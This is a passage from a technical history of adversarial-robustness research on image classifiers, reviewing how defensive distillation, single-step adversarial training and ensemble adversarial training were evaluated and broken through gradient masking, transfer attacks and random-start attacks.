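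### How much further away the adversarial examples were

All three versions of the attack succeeded on every image tested, with or without distillation. The table shows the average change needed to make a network assign an image to a randomly chosen class. The distilled networks were trained at T = 100, and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Distance | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
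|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added "almost no value" and that their L∞ attack did about equally well on distilled and undistilled networks. That is fair for MNIST, where the distances rose by 13% to 25%, but less so for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ distances each rose by about 80%.

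The larger distances would hardly protect anyone in practice. An L2 change of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each colour value by less than 3 steps out of 255, compared with about 1.5 without distillation. The average L∞ change of 0.023 is about 6/255, still below the usual budget of 8/255. So "almost no value" is a reasonable verdict on security, but too strong if it means distillation had no effect on how far adversarial examples are from the original images.

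Other measurements suggest a small, real gain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) reports results for the same L2 attack on distilled and undistilled networks with the same structure. Distillation raised the average distance the attack needed to reach a random target class from 0.372 to 0.624 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.005 to 2.240 on MNIST. The paper also introduces CLEVER, a robustness score that doesn't depend on any attack. It divides the gap between two logits by an estimate of how fast that gap can change near the image. Larger logits can't inflate the score, because they raise both numbers by the same factor. On CIFAR-10, distillation roughly doubled the score, from 0.146 to 0.307. The paper concludes that distillation does make networks more resilient, but CLEVER is estimated from sampled gradients and so doesn't guarantee robustness.

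Proofs support the same conclusion, at least for small MNIST networks. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) computes an L∞ distance within which no change to the input can make the network output a given target class. In one comparison on a three-layer network, the average distance was 0.018 without a defence. Distillation at T = 100 increased it by about 50%, to 0.027, and adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, made it about eight times as large, at 0.147. The true distance can be far larger than the proven one, so these figures are better for comparing networks than for measuring how robust each one is.

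It isn't clear why CIFAR-10 benefited more. Carlini and Wagner's undistilled CIFAR-10 network had badly overfitted, classifying 98% of its training images correctly but only 80% of new ones. Soft labels may have reduced the overfitting and moved the boundaries slightly. If so, the original argument for soft labels was partly right, but the effect was far smaller than the JSMA results had suggested.

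Carlini and Wagner also tested whether the distillation temperature affects robustness. They trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and ran JSMA on them, which reproduced the steep fall in attack success. Then they ran their own L2 attack and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the average distance to the adversarial examples. This is probably the clearest experiment in the episode, because the networks looked steadily more robust under JSMA even though the L2 attack found adversarial examples at the same distance throughout. But it used only MNIST, where distillation had made little difference, so it doesn't settle what happened on CIFAR-10.

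Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) independently confirmed the main result in *EAD*. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack and their own variant, which also penalizes the L1 distance (the sum of the sizes of all the changes). Both attacks succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image at every temperature tested.

### Attacks made on other networks

An attacker can also avoid the distilled network's gradients by generating adversarial examples on an undistilled network. With κ at 0, these examples rarely transfer, because the attack stops as soon as the first network's classification changes, and a second network with slightly different decision boundaries may still classify the image correctly.

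Carlini and Wagner therefore raised κ to make the first network misclassify inputs with high confidence. They began with two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at a κ of about 20. When the second network was distilled, the share still reached 100%, but only at a κ of 40.

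The need for a higher κ could be another sign that distillation moves the boundaries a little, or it could mean that distilled networks resemble ordinary ones less than ordinary ones resemble each other. Either way, the result shows that distillation had not removed the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner recommended the test for any new defence because it works even if the defence blocks gradients completely.

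When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a distilled network at T = 100, the Carlini–Wagner attack did somewhat worse, with its success rate peaking at nearly 88%, also at a κ of 40. Their own attack reached nearly 99% at a κ of 50, while an iterative gradient attack, which has no κ setting, stayed below 2%. They counted only images that the distilled network assigned to the chosen class, and this strict measure may account for part of the difference. They also found that success falls if κ is too high, because the search may then fail to find any example that meets the condition.

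Testing transfer with only one attack can be misleading. A defender who had tried only the iterative attack would have seen a success rate under 2% and might have concluded that distillation blocks transfer.

Papernot and colleagues, who had developed defensive distillation, also found an attack that worked against it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, they applied their substitute-model attack, which requires only the labels the target outputs, to MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on the distilled networks, but the adversarial examples it generated on the substitute fooled those networks at every temperature.

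Since scaling the logits never changes a label, the substitute learns the same boundaries however large the distilled network's logits are, and its own gradients are usable. Papernot and colleagues similarly argued that distillation reduces the gradients near the training images, while the substitute still has the gradients that FGSM needs. They classed distillation as gradient masking and concluded that future defences should aim to resist changes of realistic size as well as infinitesimal ones.

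### An unexplained result with FGSM

FGSM initially fails on a distilled network because the gradient is zero. Dividing the logits by T should fix that, but Carlini and Wagner report that distillation remained effective against FGSM even after the division. "We are unable to explain this phenomenon," they write. They cite the July 2016 report by Papernot and McDaniel, but that report describes the ordinary FGSM attack and doesn't mention dividing the logits, so it's unclear which experiment Carlini and Wagner meant.

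If the result is correct, something besides the scale of the logits must also protect distilled networks from simple attacks. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so the gradient's size doesn't matter unless it is zero. If FGSM still fails when the gradient is nonzero, the gradient at the original image must point in a poor direction for one large step. Better directions must exist, because FGSM steps computed on a substitute did fool distilled networks.

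Taking more steps seems to solve the problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that I-FGSM, the iterative version of FGSM, succeeded on every distilled network tested. It needed 250 steps on CIFAR-10 and 500 on MNIST, while 50 were enough for the other networks. Stopping at 50 would have made the distilled networks look more robust than they were.

### The same weakness in later tests

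Logit scaling has continued to mislead people who test defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examined a method that weights training images by their distance from a class boundary and had appeared robust to standard PGD. Rescaling the logits by a factor of 10 while computing the attack strengthened the gradient and got past the defence.

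An attacker can also exploit the weakness on purpose. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021) considers a case where several parties train a model together and one of them is malicious. The malicious party can use defensive distillation to make the model look robust when the defender runs a standard PGD test. It then reapplies the temperature to recover the gradient and makes adversarial examples as usual.

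Newer attacks avoid the problem by using quantities that don't depend on the scale of the logits. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that rescaling the logits doesn't change the image its attack returns, and shows that PGD can fail badly when the scale is wrong. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, replaces cross-entropy in one of its attacks with a ratio of logit differences, so any common factor cancels.

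### The 2017 extension

The developers accepted both breaks. In 2017, Papernot and McDaniel, in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, wrote that attackers could evade the original method through transfer and through optimization attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's, and they attributed the success of the latter to gradient masking. They proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds an extra "outlier" class for suspicious images. It has four steps:

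1. Train a first network on the ordinary hard labels.
2. Run each training image through this network several times with dropout switched on. Dropout removes neurons at random, so the logits vary from run to run. The total variance of the logits, σ(x), measures how uncertain the network is about the image.
3. Give each image a new label. The outlier class gets a probability of α · σ(x)/σₘₐₓ, where σₘₐₓ is the largest variance in the training set. The correct class gets the rest, and all other classes get 0.
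4. Train a second network on these labels.

Papernot and McDaniel used 20 runs per image and set α to 0.9. An image with half the maximum variance is then labeled 55% correct class and 45% outlier class. When the variance is above about 56% of the maximum, the outlier class has the larger share, and the network learns to reject the image. With α at 1 or more, the network rejected too many ordinary images.

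The revised method has little in common with the original apart from the name and the use of two networks. It no longer uses a high temperature. The first network now passes on only its uncertainty, without the information about which classes resemble each other that the developers had earlier credited for the defence's success.

They also added a penalty to the second network's loss, based on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest of the others, to counter the small changes that optimization attacks make. The printed formula can't be quite right, presumably because one of the signs is a misprint. With the constants they give, the penalty affects an image only when a wrong class's logit leads by more than 40, and then it lowers the loss as the gap widens.

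Papernot and McDaniel counted an adversarial example as handled if the network either classified it correctly or assigned it to the outlier class. They tested the method only on MNIST, with a smaller network than before. Accuracy on ordinary images was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% without the defence, and the network wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary images as outliers.

Without the defence, the network misclassified 90.8% of adversarial examples from a fast gradient attack, 92.2% from JSMA and 96.0% from a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. With it, the network handled a large fraction of the fast-gradient and JSMA examples when the L2 change was below 4. That limit is large for MNIST, as the L2 attack had succeeded against the original defence with an average change of only 2.2. Changes above about 5 began to alter the digit itself.

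The Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded when κ was between 2 and 2.5, a range Papernot and McDaniel called an "evasion window". They considered this less serious when the attacker has no access to the network, because examples made with a κ of about 2 transfer less well between architectures. It is a real weakness against a white-box attacker, and finding it required adjusting only one setting of an existing attack.

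Papernot and McDaniel did test for gradient masking this time. They made adversarial examples on substitute networks with the same architecture and training data, some with the defence and some without, and tried them on the defended network. The error rates were similar to those of the white-box attacks, so the usual sign of gradient masking was missing. This is reasonable evidence that the extension fixed the original fault, but not that it would withstand an attacker who designs a loss around the outlier class and the penalty. Papernot and McDaniel described their evaluation as preliminary.

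No independent test of the extension seems to have followed. A 2018 survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, notes that the extension addressed the numerical instabilities of the original. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes the changes and repeats the developers' view that the method is appealing mainly because the defender doesn't have to generate adversarial examples. Neither reports an attack on it. Papernot and McDaniel had suggested combining the extension with adversarial training, which does require generating such examples.

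## 2016 to 2017: single-step adversarial training and why its robustness misled

Adversarial training attacks a network throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. The first researchers to try it made each example with a slow optimization method, which limited how much they could experiment. FGSM was fast enough to remove that limit. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM images, and its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

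In the same experiment, FGSM images made on the undefended classifier gave the adversarially trained one an error rate of 19.6%, slightly higher than the rate for images made with its own gradients. A transfer attack that beats a white-box attack is a sign of gradient masking. The difference was small on MNIST but was later found to be much larger on ImageNet.

### A minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations

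Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, and Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, both wrote the goal of adversarial training as one optimization problem. Mądry and colleagues later made it the centre of their work. With θ for the network's weights and E for the average over images x and labels y, it is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

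In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the defender chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the worst-case loss for an image is close to zero, the network classifies that image correctly under any attack that stays within the budget.

Huang and colleagues showed that, under fairly mild conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient computed at the worst-case image. The defender can therefore minimize the worst-case loss by replacing each training image with its worst-case version and training as usual. Nobody can find the exact worst-case version for a large network, so the defender must use an attack to approximate it.

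Training against a stronger attack takes more computation. Shaham and colleagues considered a full search at every training step impractical and took a single gradient step instead, which they expected to double the training time. Training with an N-step attack typically takes about N times as long as usual, according to *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020). The extra time was manageable for small digit images but much less so for ImageNet, where PGD training did not appear until *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which used 53 parallel workers.

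### Adversarial training on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with single-step attacks. Each training step worked like this:

1. Take a batch of 32 images.
2. Replace 16 of them with Step-LL examples made on the network in its current state.
3. Update the weights on the mixed batch, giving each adversarial example 0.3 times the weight of a clean image.

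Under this weighting, the adversarial examples made up about 23% of the total weight in the loss. Generating them increased the number of gradient computations by roughly half. A 20-step attack would have raised the total to about 11 times the usual number.

Kurakin and his coauthors also varied the perturbation limit ε, drawing a new value between 0 and 16 for each image, because a network trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value. They trained for about 150,000 steps on 50 machines, using only clean images for the first 10,000 steps.

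Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%. The table shows the accuracy under attack.

| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Step-LL | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| Step-LL, iterated | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Step-LL, iterated | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| I-FGSM | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 25.9% |
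| I-FGSM | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.2% |

The defence looked nearly perfect against Step-LL but made almost no difference against iterative attacks. Under I-FGSM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. A change of only 2 brightness levels out of 255 reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to about 30%.

Kurakin and colleagues reported this failure. They had also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation, significantly reduced accuracy on clean images and did not make the network robust. They suggested that much larger networks might be needed. Saving computation was therefore the main, but not the only, reason for using single-step attacks on ImageNet.

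### Label leaking

A network trained and tested with FGSM classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, 86.2% of FGSM images at ε = 2, and 88.7% at ε = 8.

They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and it changes the image in a simple, predictable way. A network trained on many such images can learn to recognize the pattern and infer the label from it. They counted a label as leaked if the network correctly classified an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassified one made from the same image without using that label.

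Label leaking disappeared under attacks that don't use the true label, such as Step-LL, and under iterative attacks, whose perturbations are more varied. "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" advised against testing robustness with the usual form of FGSM and suggested replacing the true label with the network's predicted label. It also re-examined the 2014 digit classifier and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, too few to notice in the error rates.

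This explanation may be incomplete, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even with examples made without the true label. The paper also finds a slightly negative correlation between gradients at budgets of about 1 to 3. A step that should raise the loss may then lower it, which would make the image easier to classify even without a hidden clue to the label.

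### Why the network seemed safe from black-box attacks

The weakness to iterative attacks seemed less serious if the attacker could not access the network's weights. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial examples on one network, kept those that fooled it, and measured how many also fooled another. At ε = 16, 47% to 59% of FGSM examples transferred, compared with 30% to 46% for I-FGSM and only 9% to 15% for iterated Step-LL. They concluded that poor transfer "provides indirect robustness against black box adversarial attacks".

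The reasoning was that a black-box attacker would have no good option, because the network resists single-step examples, which transfer well, and the iterative examples that do defeat it transfer badly.

The first half of this argument relied on single-step examples made with the trained network's own gradients. The transfer rates came from four networks with ordinary training, so they don't show how well the adversarially trained network resists single-step examples made with other networks. Resisting one particular white-box attack does not imply black-box robustness, though resisting every white-box attack would.

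### The second minimum

Tramèr and colleagues tested the missing case on the same Inception v3 network and on an Inception ResNet v2 that they trained in the same way. They argued that single-step training has two very different solutions. It replaces the inner maximum with the output of the attack, x′, and so minimizes the average of L(θ, x′, y). In the first solution, θ*, the network is robust:

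L(θ*, x′, y) ≈ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ*, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

In the second, which they call degenerate, the loss on x′ is also low, but only because the attack is poor:

L(θ*, x′, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ*, x + δ, y)

The second solution is possible because the attack uses the gradients of the network being trained. Changing the weights changes both the altered image the attack produces and how the network classifies it.

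A one-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the attack can change the pixel by up to 0.1, and the loss at the original image is 0.1, which corresponds to 90% confidence in the right class. Darkening the pixel leaves the loss about the same. Brightening it lowers the loss very slightly at first, then raises it to 3.0 at the edge of the budget, where the right class gets only 5%. Because of the initial dip, the gradient at the original image points toward darkening, so FGSM darkens the pixel by the full 0.1 and the loss stays at about 0.1. Training on that image barely changes the model, even though brightening the pixel by the same amount would have produced an adversarial example.

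Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, where an agent does well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

### Evidence that the attack had become weaker

In a test on 1,000 images, Step-LL reached on average 19% of the loss of a strong iterative attack on the ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained one. Step-LL was therefore a rough substitute for the inner maximum even before adversarial training, and a worse one afterward. The true maximum may be higher than the iterative attack's result, so the real percentages could be lower still.

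The single-step and multi-step perturbations also became less aligned. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

In their most direct test, at a perturbation budget of 16, the adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of the Step-LL images made with its own gradients and up to 36.3% of those transferred from other networks. It misclassified 22.0% of clean images, so the white-box attack raised its error rate by less than 5 percentage points, while the best transfer attack raised it by about 14.

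Adversarial training reduced the white-box error rate by 43 points compared with an undefended Inception v3, from 69.6% to 26.6%. It reduced the error rate on adversarial images transferred from Inception v4 by only 7.5 points, from 43.8% to 36.3%. The second figure is a much better measure of what the training achieved, because the transferred images don't depend on the trained network's own gradients.

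Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the Step-LL images made on the ordinary Inception v3 and 31.1% of those made on the adversarially trained one. If the adversarially trained network had simply learned to recognize Step-LL images, the images made on it would have been as harmful to other networks as those made on the ordinary one.

Label leaking can't explain the result either, because Step-LL doesn't use the true label. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on MNIST with a version of FGSM that used the predicted label. One of their networks misclassified 3.7% of the FGSM images made using its own gradients and 29.3% of those made using a network with a different architecture.

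An exception on MNIST supports their account. One architecture included input dropout, which randomly blanks some pixels during training. That model misclassified more of its own FGSM images (11.6%) than transferred ones (at most 8.9%), as one would expect. Without input dropout, the figures were 4.3% and 17.9%. Random blanking probably made the training attacks more varied and therefore harder to weaken. They didn't use input dropout on ImageNet, where earlier work had found that it significantly reduced accuracy.

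This is a different kind of gradient masking from the one defensive distillation produced. Distillation made gradients vanish, but the adversarially trained network's gradients were larger than the ordinary network's, with an average norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10. They were misleading because the loss curved sharply close to each image, so the slope at the image was of little use for predicting the loss further away. Rescaling the logits, as attackers did with distilled networks, doesn't help because FGSM and Step-LL use only the gradient's signs.

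### How training reaches the second minimum

The existence of a degenerate solution doesn't explain why training would reach it. Goodfellow and colleagues had already pointed out that no useful gradient passes through the sign function. The weight updates therefore don't account for how they will change the attack, and training doesn't directly favor weights that weaken it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) observed the change during training. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a budget of 8/255. At first, FGSM was nearly as strong as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Then, around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Tramèr and colleagues had described the degenerate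 solution as a possibility for highly expressive networks, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, proposes that the weights drift to the collapsed solution. Pan saved an FGSM-trained network's weights every 100 batches and compared the collapsed weights with a running average that was still robust. On a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD fell by roughly 70% to 77% of its value. If the training loss barely differs between the two solutions, it can't pull the network back to the robust one. This is strong evidence for the two-solution account, though the images were much smaller than those in the ImageNet work.

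### Starting from a random point

If the misleading curvature is confined to the area right around the image, an attacker can take a small random step before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues called this attack R+FGSM:

x′ = x + α · sign(N(0, I))

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y))

N(0, I) is random noise with an independent value for each pixel, so the first step moves every pixel up or down by α at random. The second step uses the rest of the budget and computes the gradient at x′ instead of x. R+Step-LL does the same with the least likely class and the sign reversed. In the one-pixel example, a random step of 0.05 brightens the pixel half the time, and from there the gradient leads to the adversarial example.

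The attack caused more errors than FGSM on every network tested, even though it uses part of its budget on a random step. With α at half of ε, as in the paper's ImageNet tests, the second step cancels the first wherever the two have opposite signs, leaving those pixels unchanged. The table gives error rates at a budget of 16, with a two-step version of Step-LL for comparison.

| Network | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two-step Step-LL |
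|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

For the adversarially trained Inception v3, adding a random step before the single gradient step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. This attack was stronger than the two-step attack, which computes two gradients, the first at the original image. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. This was not true of the Inception ResNet v2, where the two-step attack was stronger.

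The random step mainly helps white-box attackers. Adversarial images made on Inception v4 and transferred to the adversarially trained Inception v3 caused an error rate of 31.4% with the random step and 36.3% without it.

Tramèr and colleagues tried the obvious response, training on R+FGSM examples, for 100 passes through MNIST. The network classified more than 90% of R+FGSM images correctly, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD was only 18.0%. In 2017 this looked like the same failure again, with high accuracy against the training attack and low accuracy against a stronger one, though Wong and colleagues later had more success with a different random start. Tramèr and colleagues' own remedy, ensemble adversarial training, was to generate some of the training examples on other networks, whose gradients the network being trained could not affect.

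## 2017: ensemble adversarial training and its results against transferred attacks

Tramèr and colleagues considered two alternatives to ensemble adversarial training. Training on a stronger attack takes far more computation. Another group had suggested training a second network to generate the adversarial examples, but that would probably need careful tuning to keep either network from becoming too strong for the other. They thought their own method was simpler.

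### The training procedure

The defender first picks a few networks that have already finished ordinary training. Each training step then works like this:

1. Draw a source network at random, either the network in training or one of the pre-trained ones.
2. Take a batch of images and replace half of them with Step-LL examples made on the source, aimed at the class that the source considers least likely.
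3. Update the network in training on the mixed batch, with the correct labels. The pre-trained networks stay the same.

Let φ be the weights of a pre-trained source and θ the weights of the network in training. The loss on an adversarial example is

L(θ, x′, y), with x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(φ, x, ℓ))

In ordinary single-step training, φ and θ are the same, which allows the degenerate solution. When φ is fixed, distorting the network's own gradient does not change x′, so the loss falls only if the network gets better at classifying x′. The degenerate solution still gives a low loss on batches whose adversarial examples are computed from the network's own gradient, but those were only a third or a quarter of all batches in the ImageNet experiments.

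The fixed networks might allow a different shortcut. Attacks computed on them perturb a given image the same way every time, so a flexible network could learn to recognize those perturbations without becoming robust to others. Choosing the source network at random adds some variety, but a fair test has to use attacks from networks that were not used in training.

The pre-trained networks don't change, so the defender can save computation by computing their gradients once and storing them. With two pre-trained networks, only about one batch in three then needs an extra gradient computation for the attack, whereas ordinary single-step training needs one for every batch.

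But training also took longer. The Inception v3 networks needed about 280 passes through ImageNet, compared with 187 for the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step examples. Suppose training on an image takes one unit of computation and attacking it takes one more. The ordinary method then uses 1.5 units per image in each pass, or about 280 per image over the whole run. The ensemble method with stored gradients uses about 1.17 units per image in each pass and 327 over the run, 17% more. Tramèr and colleagues did not store the gradients, so by the same count their runs used about 50% more computation than the ordinary method. They also had to halve the batch size to fit all the networks into memory, and they attributed the slower training partly to this and partly to the harder examples.

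### A bound on the error under future attacks

Tramèr and colleagues supported the method with a theorem from domain adaptation, the part of learning theory that deals with training on data from some sources and testing on data from another. Here the sources are the attacks A₁ to Aₖ made on the pre-trained networks, and the test data come from a future attacker, A*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network h in a class H satisfies

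|R̂(h) − R(h, A*)| ≤ disc(A₁…Aₖ, A*) + 2·Rad(H) + O(√(ln(1/δ)/N))

R̂(h) is the network's average loss on N training examples, and R(h, A*) is its expected loss on the future attacker's examples. Rad(H), the Rademacher complexity, measures how well networks in the class can fit random labels. It shrinks towards zero as N grows, and so does the last term. The discrepancy, disc, does not:

disc = (1/k) · Σᵢ max over h₁, h₂ of | P[h₁(x′) = h₂(x′) under Aᵢ] − P[h₁(x′) = h₂(x′) under A*] |

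For each training attack, the discrepancy measures the largest change in any two networks' rate of agreement when the future attack replaces it. If there is only one training attack, and two networks agree on 90% of its images but only 60% of the future attack's, the discrepancy is at least 0.3. A network with a 5% error rate on the training attack could then have a 35% error rate on the future attack without violating the bound.

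Stated informally, the theorem bounds the error rate as long as the future attacker is not "much stronger", on average, than the attackers used in training. The formal condition limits how different the attacks can be. Roughly, if one network is more robust than another to the training attacks, it should also be more robust to the future one. The theorem doesn't require the future attacker to stay within the L∞ budget.

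The bound depends heavily on this assumption, and an attacker has good reason to break it by choosing an attack unlike those used in training. Tramèr and colleagues gave no estimate of the discrepancy for any real attack. It may well be large, because it is defined as the maximum over all pairs of networks in the class. If the class is flexible enough to contain two networks that agree on one attack's images and disagree on another's, the discrepancy is close to 1 and the bound allows almost any error rate. For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues considered stronger guarantees out of reach and relied on experiments.

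### The ImageNet experiments

"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" describes three networks trained with this method. One Inception v3 had two pre-trained networks as sources of adversarial examples, an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet v2. Another Inception v3 had those two plus an Inception ResNet v2. The third network, an Inception ResNet v2, had ordinary versions of Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2 as its sources.

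The attacks came from three networks held out of training: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. Tramèr and colleagues ran five attacks (Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, I-FGSM, and PGD with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss) on each network and on all three together, for 20 attacks in total. They used a budget of 16/256 and 10,000 random test images. The table gives error rates. The fourth column shows the highest rate among the 20 attacks, and the last column shows that rate minus the clean error.

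| Network and training | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack | Rise over clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 29.2 points |
| Inception v3, single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% | 18.8 points |
| Inception v3, ensemble, two sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 10.4 points |
| Inception v3, ensemble, three sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% | 9.2 points |
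| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% | 24.8 points |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% | 14.7 points |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% | 6.8 points |

For Inception v3, the worst attack raised the error rate by 51.2 − 22.0 = 29.2 points without a defence. Ordinary single-step adversarial training cut this increase to 18.8 points, and training with adversarial examples from two other networks cut it to 10.4. Ordinary adversarial training therefore gave slightly more than half of the total improvement. The results were similar for Inception ResNet v2, where the increase was 24.8 points without a defence, 14.7 with ordinary adversarial training and 6.8 with examples from other networks. Tramèr and colleagues give the last figure as 7.4 because they subtract the undefended network's clean error, so their figure includes the 0.6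 points of accuracy that the defended network lost on ordinary images.

These gains are far too large to be chance, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. The difference between using two pre-trained sources (34.0%) and three (33.4%) is within that margin. Adding the third source raised the white-box Step-LL error from 30.0% to 43.3%, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to the network training on its own examples in a quarter of the batches instead of a third. They concluded that the main benefit came from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that more varied examples added little.

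"Worst" here means the single attack with the highest error rate over all the images. An attacker who could try all 20 attacks on each image and needed only one to work would do at least as well and probably better. The paper doesn't report the error rate for that case.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found a similar gain in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They were proposing a rival defence, so they had no reason to overstate the accuracy of this one. They attacked an ensemble-trained Inception v3 with FGSM and four-step I-FGSM images made on Inception v4. At a perturbation budget of 16, its accuracy was 62.0%, compared with 41.0% for the undefended network. At a budget of 4, the figures were 72.4% and 61.2%.

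### Iterative attacks and what the paper claimed

The most damaging of the 20 attacks were the single-step FGSM ones. Several others were iterative, but they did less damage because they transferred poorly, and attacking all three held-out networks at once did not help. The results are therefore not evidence of robustness to iterative attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues say that their networks are not robust to iterative attacks made with the networks' own gradients, or to the single-step attack with a random start. They omit the error rates because these were similar to those of the network with ordinary single-step training, which had a 64.8% error rate under the random-start attack. The new method therefore added almost no protection against an attacker with access to the weights.

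Tramèr and colleagues claimed robustness against attackers who cannot see the network's weights or send it queries. They argued that iterative attacks matter in this setting only if they transfer reliably. That was reasonable given the attacks available in early 2017, but it made the defence depend on those attacks transferring poorly. Later attacks transferred much better, and Tramèr and colleagues noted in an April 2020 update that one of them reduced their best network's accuracy to 22%.

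They also left query attacks for future work. In the first version of the paper, from May 2017, they estimated that working out a gradient from the network's probabilities would take more than 130,000 queries for each ImageNet image. That is a practical obstacle for an attacker, but it is not evidence of how many adversarial examples exist.

### How much gradient masking remained

White-box Step-LL caused more errors in the ensemble-trained networks than in those with ordinary single-step adversarial training. This is partly a real loss of robustness, because the ensemble-trained networks were trained on fewer adversarial examples generated from their own models. But some of the single-step networks' robustness to this attack had come from gradient masking, so a higher error rate can also mean that masking no longer weakens the attack.

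The first version of the paper uses Step-LL for both the white-box and the transferred attack, so their results can be compared directly. The transferred images come from Inception v4.

| Inception v3, training | White-box Step-LL | Transferred Step-LL |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 26.8% | 36.5% |
| Ensemble, two sources | 30.0% | 30.4% |
| Ensemble, three sources | 43.1% | 29.6% |

The transferred attack was clearly stronger than the white-box attack only with ordinary single-step training. With two pre-trained source models the attacks were about equal, and with three the white-box attack was stronger, as it should be.

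Other measurements also suggest less masking. Single-step training had cut the loss caused by Step-LL from 19% to 7% of the loss caused by a strong iterative attack. Ensemble training raised that figure to 13% with two pre-trained sources and 18% with three. A two-step attack was also stronger than the random-start attack again, so the networks' gradients were a better guide than a random direction.

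Tramèr and colleagues also tried to measure how much space the adversarial examples take up by searching, for each of 500 correctly classified images, for up to 100 perturbations at right angles to one another that would each fool the network. They found more than 50 for about 30% of the images on the ordinary Inception v3. On the network with single-step training and a budget of 10 or more, they found none for about 80% of the images, but 90 or more for most of the rest. With ensemble training, only a small fraction of images had many such perturbations.

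The search builds its perturbations from the network's own gradient, so it can miss adversarial examples if that gradient is misleading. The researchers suspected this had happened for the 80% of images where the search found none. The result for the ensemble-trained network is more believable because its gradients were better, but it still covers only directions aligned with the gradient.

### Results on MNIST

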